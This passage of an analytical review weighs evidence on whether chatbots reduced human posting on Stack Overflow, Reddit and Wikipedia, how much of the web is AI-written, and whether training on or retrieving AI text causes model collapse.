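AI-written posts could have hidden a decline in human-written ones. Using AI-text detectors, the researchers estimate that by 2024–25 the AI-written share of posts had grown 2 to 3 percentage points more in informational communities than in hobby communities. That difference would be too small to hide even the smallest decline that earlier researchers had reported for Reddit, 8.3%, which would have required about 5 points. The researchers are less sure about replies, because neither detector could reliably recognise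 short comments written by some newer models.

They also repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when the estimated effect should have been zero. The estimates averaged close to zero for the informational communities, but not for communities built on casual curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive. Posts there fell by 18% relative to the hobby communities after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been falling by about 18% a year for at least five years, so the drop is not strong evidence of an effect.

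Ibrahim and Zaki argue that drift of this kind could explain the declines in earlier studies. They say that none of the five studies they reviewed had a comparison group that covered the same months and that AI couldn't easily replace. This seems too harsh on del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, whose comparison sites roughly meet both conditions. Those researchers also checked whether the sites had moved together before the release, and they still found a decline when they allowed each site its own trend and extended the data back to 2019.

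The criticism is still partly valid. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared one affected site with four others, so they would have counted anything that happened only to Stack Overflow as an effect of ChatGPT. Without placebo dates, it is hard to know how often such sites drift 25% apart in six months by chance. The moderators' strike can't explain the result, since it began in June 2023, after their data ended. Ordinary drift couldn't explain the later decline either. Stack Overflow kept only 8% of its questions after three years, while a steady loss of 18% a year would have left 55%.

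Ibrahim and Zaki think the two sites probably differ. Stack Overflow has strict rules about what people may ask, so someone with a borderline question has more reason to try a chatbot. People may also go to Reddit for the judgment of someone who has been in their position. If so, how people respond to AI depends heavily on why they contribute, as Kallel and El Louadi expected.

The Reddit result may also have changed as more people adopted AI. Posting in the informational communities, relative to the hobby ones, was 24% higher in 2024–25 than in 2021–22. Ibrahim and Zaki don't attribute the rise to ChatGPT, because Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in early 2024 and began showing AI summaries in search soon afterwards. Still, the rise is hard to reconcile with a large hidden decline.

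### Readers and editors of Wikipedia

PPC Land reports that human traffic to Wikipedia fell by 8% over a year, while total visits rose because of crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically. Someone who asks a chatbot instead of opening an article may still learn the same information, and the article stays online for others. Losing editors would be more serious, because nobody would correct existing articles or write new ones.

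The two losses can be connected, since a person who never visits an article is unlikely to notice its mistakes. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu and colleagues, including Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, 2025) looked at both. As Acemoglu and colleagues summarize it, people read and wrote less in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute for Wikipedia. Ibrahim and Zaki describe the paper's estimated effects on contributions as "bounded". Comparing kinds of articles can show where editing fell most, but not how much Wikipedia lost overall, because editors may have moved to other subjects.

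Kim and colleagues cite an interview study in which experienced Wikipedia editors used AI to explore and contribute to new topics. Newcomers had less success, because other editors rejected AI-assisted changes that broke the site's guidelines. AI may therefore help current editors do more without making it easier for newcomers to replace them.

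## Whether AI-written text degrades the written record and later models

People read AI-written text, and AI companies collect it to train their next models. The harm to readers or to those models depends partly on how much of it there is.

### How much of the web is AI-written

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues found in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), a Pew Research Center study, that 10% of English-language web pages showed significant signs of AI writing in July 2026. They drew 10,000 pages at random from each of 49 snapshots in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI developers use for training. Open Pangram, an AI-text detector, scored each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-written), and the researchers counted every page that scored at least 0.2. The 10% can therefore include pages that a person wrote and a chatbot heavily edited.

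Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. Both figures can be right, because much of the web is older than ChatGPT. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, so the 35% is based on at most 1,500 pages from the July snapshot, and Pew cautions that dated pages aren't a random subset of the web. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, also found about 35%, using pages from the Internet Archive. Their figure is for newly published websites in mid-2025, a year earlier, so the two estimates agree less closely than they appear to.

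*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive and main detector as Pew, but estimated that 24% of all pages and 33% of English pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. Its estimate is higher partly because it left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, such as login pages. It also corrected for the detector's mistakes. In one benchmark test, the detector caught only 72% of fully AI-written English texts, so a simple count of flagged pages misses many. By the paper's calculation, the detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages if short pages were included, which still leaves part of the gap with Pew's 10% unexplained.

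Visokay and colleagues give a range of 22.9% to 24.4% for their overall estimate, but the real uncertainty is larger because they assume that the detector's error rates changed only once, after 2021. In a trial on a smaller sample, they let the false-positive rate keep changing. This fitted the data about equally well and gave a final share anywhere between 9% and 22%. But some signs of a rise don't depend on detectors. Bestvater and colleagues found that words chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "testament", had more than doubled in frequency since 2023.

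AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues found it on 12% of pages in the most central group of sites, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union, and on 28% in the least central group. On .gov and .edu sites the share was about 6%. The least-linked 99% of sites, which include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, accounted for 79% of the increase since 2021. People therefore probably read less AI text than its share of pages suggests, although links are only a rough guide to readership.

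Chatbots may be drawing on more AI-written text. *RAG Collapse* checked the pages that ChatGPT cited in answer to about 1,000 questions, and a detector classified 43% of them as wholly or partly AI-written in June 2026, up from 39% in January. Most of the questions asked for comparisons, such as the best restaurants in a city, and marketers have a reason to publish pages that answer them. The June figure for other questions was 28%.

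### Wikipedia's rules and their limits

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran two AI detectors on new English Wikipedia articles from August 2024. They set the detectors to flag 1% of articles written before capable chatbots existed. At that setting, the detectors flagged more than 5% of the new articles, so at least 4% were probably AI-written. The flagged articles tended to be lower quality, and many were promotional. The share for the whole encyclopedia would have been much lower, since the study covered only new articles from one month.

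English Wikipedia's editors have since tightened their rules. In August 2025 they allowed administrators to quickly delete pages with signs of unreviewed chatbot output, such as a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user or a reference to a source that doesn't exist. In March 2026 they prohibited the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions for translation and for light copyediting of an editor's own text. The ban also covers people who check the output carefully, but they are hard to identify because a fluent article with real sources may give no sign that a model wrote it.

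Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, represent moderation as a gate that admits some AI text and rejects the rest:

growth of the archive = human contributions + AI text that passes the gate − material lost

They fitted this and four related equations to Wikipedia before and after ChatGPT's release, and found that AI additions rose while human contributions fell. The fall in human contributions is consistent with the declines on other sites, but the model can't show whether AI text makes Wikipedia worse, because it assumes that it does. It sets the accuracy of AI answers equal to the archive's quality multiplied by a skill score below 1, so AI text is always less accurate than the archive's average and adding it lowers that average.

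### What happens when models learn from models

The basic mechanism of model collapse needs no language model. Take 100 numbers at random from a bell curve, fit a new bell curve to them, draw 100 numbers from the new curve, and repeat. Suppose that each fit estimates the variance by averaging the squared distances from the sample's own mean, which means dividing by n, the sample size. The sample's mean is always at least as close to its own numbers as the true mean is, so this estimate is slightly too small on average:

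expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

With n = 100, the curve loses 1% of its variance per generation on average. After 100 generations the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. At that variance, if the centre hadn't moved, values more than 2 of the original standard deviations from it would have fallen from 1 in 22 of the total to about 1 in 1,000.

A typical run loses even more variance than the average, because a few runs that happen to widen pull the average up. In half of all runs, the variance falls below about 13%. Dividing by n − 1 removes the bias, so the expected variance stays constant, but half of all runs still end below about 36%. Chance alone narrows most curves because a generation that happens to be narrow becomes the starting point for the next.

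Shumailov and colleagues tested the same process on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles, then had it write a continuation of each passage. They trained the next model on these continuations and repeated the process for nine generations. Given a passage about medieval church architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They call the initial loss of the tails of the distribution early collapse, and the later breakdown, when the output usually varies very little, late collapse.

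In a second version of the experiment, they kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, and the models got only slightly worse. Likewise, in the bell curve example, if 10 of every 100 numbers come from the original curve, the expected variance settles at about 95% of its starting value.

### Replacing human data or adding to it

Both experiments discard most of the old data at each step. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) argues that developers are more likely to add new synthetic data to what they already have. In a simple statistical model, the error grows steadily with each generation if the data are replaced, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its first-generation level if they accumulate. The same contrast appeared in experiments with small language models and with models that generate images and molecules.

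The bell curve shows why accumulation works. The first fit still removes 1% of the variance. The second uses 200 numbers, half of them original, and removes only a quarter of 1%. The third removes a ninth of 1%, and so on. These losses add up to about 1.6%, so the curve keeps about 98% of its variance however long the process runs. After 100 generations, only 1% of the data is original, but the early synthetic data is nearly as good because it comes from curves that had barely changed. But accumulation can't supply what nobody wrote down, such as fixes for new bugs.

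*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Dohmatob and colleagues, reaches a more pessimistic result. In their mathematical model, if even about 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more data can stop improving performance. Random errors cancel out as a dataset grows, but synthetic data also have systematic errors, which remain if the synthetic share stays the same. Larger models can make the problem worse, at least up to a certain size.

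These results are compatible because the researchers asked different questions: Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether errors grow without limit over generations, and Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether more data still helps. A bell curve that keeps 98% of its variance has collapsed if collapse means any lasting loss compared with human data, but not if it means that the variance approaches zero. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions of model collapse in the research, some incompatible. They argue that several of the worst scenarios depend on unrealistic conditions and are easy to avoid. This is a fair criticism of predictions that training on its own output will destroy AI, though slower losses of rare material remain possible.

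### One model or many

Most of these experiments follow a single model, while real models also train on text from competing models. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* compares groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small models. Each group split the same total amount of data equally among its members. After every round, the researchers pooled the models' output, shuffled it and divided it again for the next round of training. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better.

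The single model started best because it had the most data, but it deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 started badly and improved. The group of four did best on average over ten rounds. With a larger model of 350 million parameters, the single model collapsed more severely and the best group size rose to 16. Replacing 10% of the synthetic data with original text helped the single model most and reduced the differences between groups, but using several models still gave better results in the long run.

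The researchers' explanation is that a model learns little from text that resembles what it would have written anyway, whereas another model's text may contain something it lacks. This makes sense if the models differ, as theirs did because each began with a different part of the data. Commercial models train on largely overlapping parts of the web, so models from five companies may vary much less than five models in the experiment. Perplexity on a general set of Wikipedia articles is also a poor measure of whether a group of models preserves rare facts.

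### Chatbots that find their own answers

A chatbot's answers can also become less varied without retraining, if it searches the web and finds articles based on its earlier answers. In *RAG Collapse*, researchers at Graphite Growth, a marketing company, gave a model a question and a set of real web pages, and collected ten answers. They had the model expand one of its answers into an article, added the article to the pages and asked again. In the most realistic version, the original pages stayed available and a search tool chose which passages the model saw.

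For each question that asked for a comparison, the researchers counted the ten answers as collapsed if they all named exactly the same things. In one test of the search version with 101 such questions, 2% had collapsed at the start and 77% at the end. Across all versions and models, 80% of 1,528 simulations ended in collapse. The answers stayed varied when the researchers added no articles.

Common items can disappear too. All ten initial answers to a question about the best video games of all time included *Half-Life*, but after ten rounds none did. Of the items that every initial answer mentioned, 7% to 10% eventually dropped out. When the researchers repeated one question nine times, different names survived each time, so the final list depended heavily on chance.

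The cause seems to be a model's bias toward its own answers, more than toward AI writing in general. In one comparison, models cited 39% of the articles based on their own answers, 9% of other AI-written pages and 7% of human-written ones. Most of the gap remained after the researchers controlled for page quality. The total share of AI text on the web may therefore be a poor guide to this risk, because one page that repeats a chatbot's answer can have more influence than several pages written with another system.

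These simulations probably overstate how quickly collapse happens, because the only new articles in them are based on the model's answers, whereas real critics keep reviewing games. The researchers haven't shown that collapse is already happening in commercial chatbots, which may have safeguards such as removing near-duplicate search results. This kind of collapse should also be easier to reverse than collapse through training, because the model doesn't change and the original pages still exist.

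### Harm to models and harm to readers

Leading models kept improving through 2026 while AI text spread across the web. This is good evidence that current training methods avoid a general collapse, but weaker evidence that they preserve rare knowledge. Suppose a test has 990 common questions and 10 rare ones. If a model's accuracy rises from 80% to 90% on the common questions and falls from 50% to 10% on the rare ones, its overall score still rises from 79.7% to 89.2%. Researchers would need to test rare facts separately to notice the loss. The best sign that models aren't generally losing rare knowledge is that newer models gave more varied answers in the study by Wright and colleagues, which stops at 2025.

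Developers can protect their models by keeping old data, paying for new human writing and filtering what they collect. Filtering alone would cut the AI-written share from 33% to about 13%, using a detector that catches 72% of AI text and wrongly flags 4.5% of human pages, roughly the rates that Visokay and colleagues report for English. If Dohmatob and colleagues are right, even that share could limit what developers gain from more data. But some AI text is accurate and useful for training, especially where a program can check it, so a developer may not want to remove all of it.

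These measures don't help someone who searches the web and finds ten versions of the same article. According to the abstract quoted in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026), Dolezal and colleagues found that more AI text was associated with less variety of meaning and a more positive tone. They found no statistically significant evidence that it made the web less accurate or less varied in style. So far, readers seem more likely to find a narrower range of ideas than more errors, although a study of the whole web could easily miss a decline in accuracy on obscure subjects.
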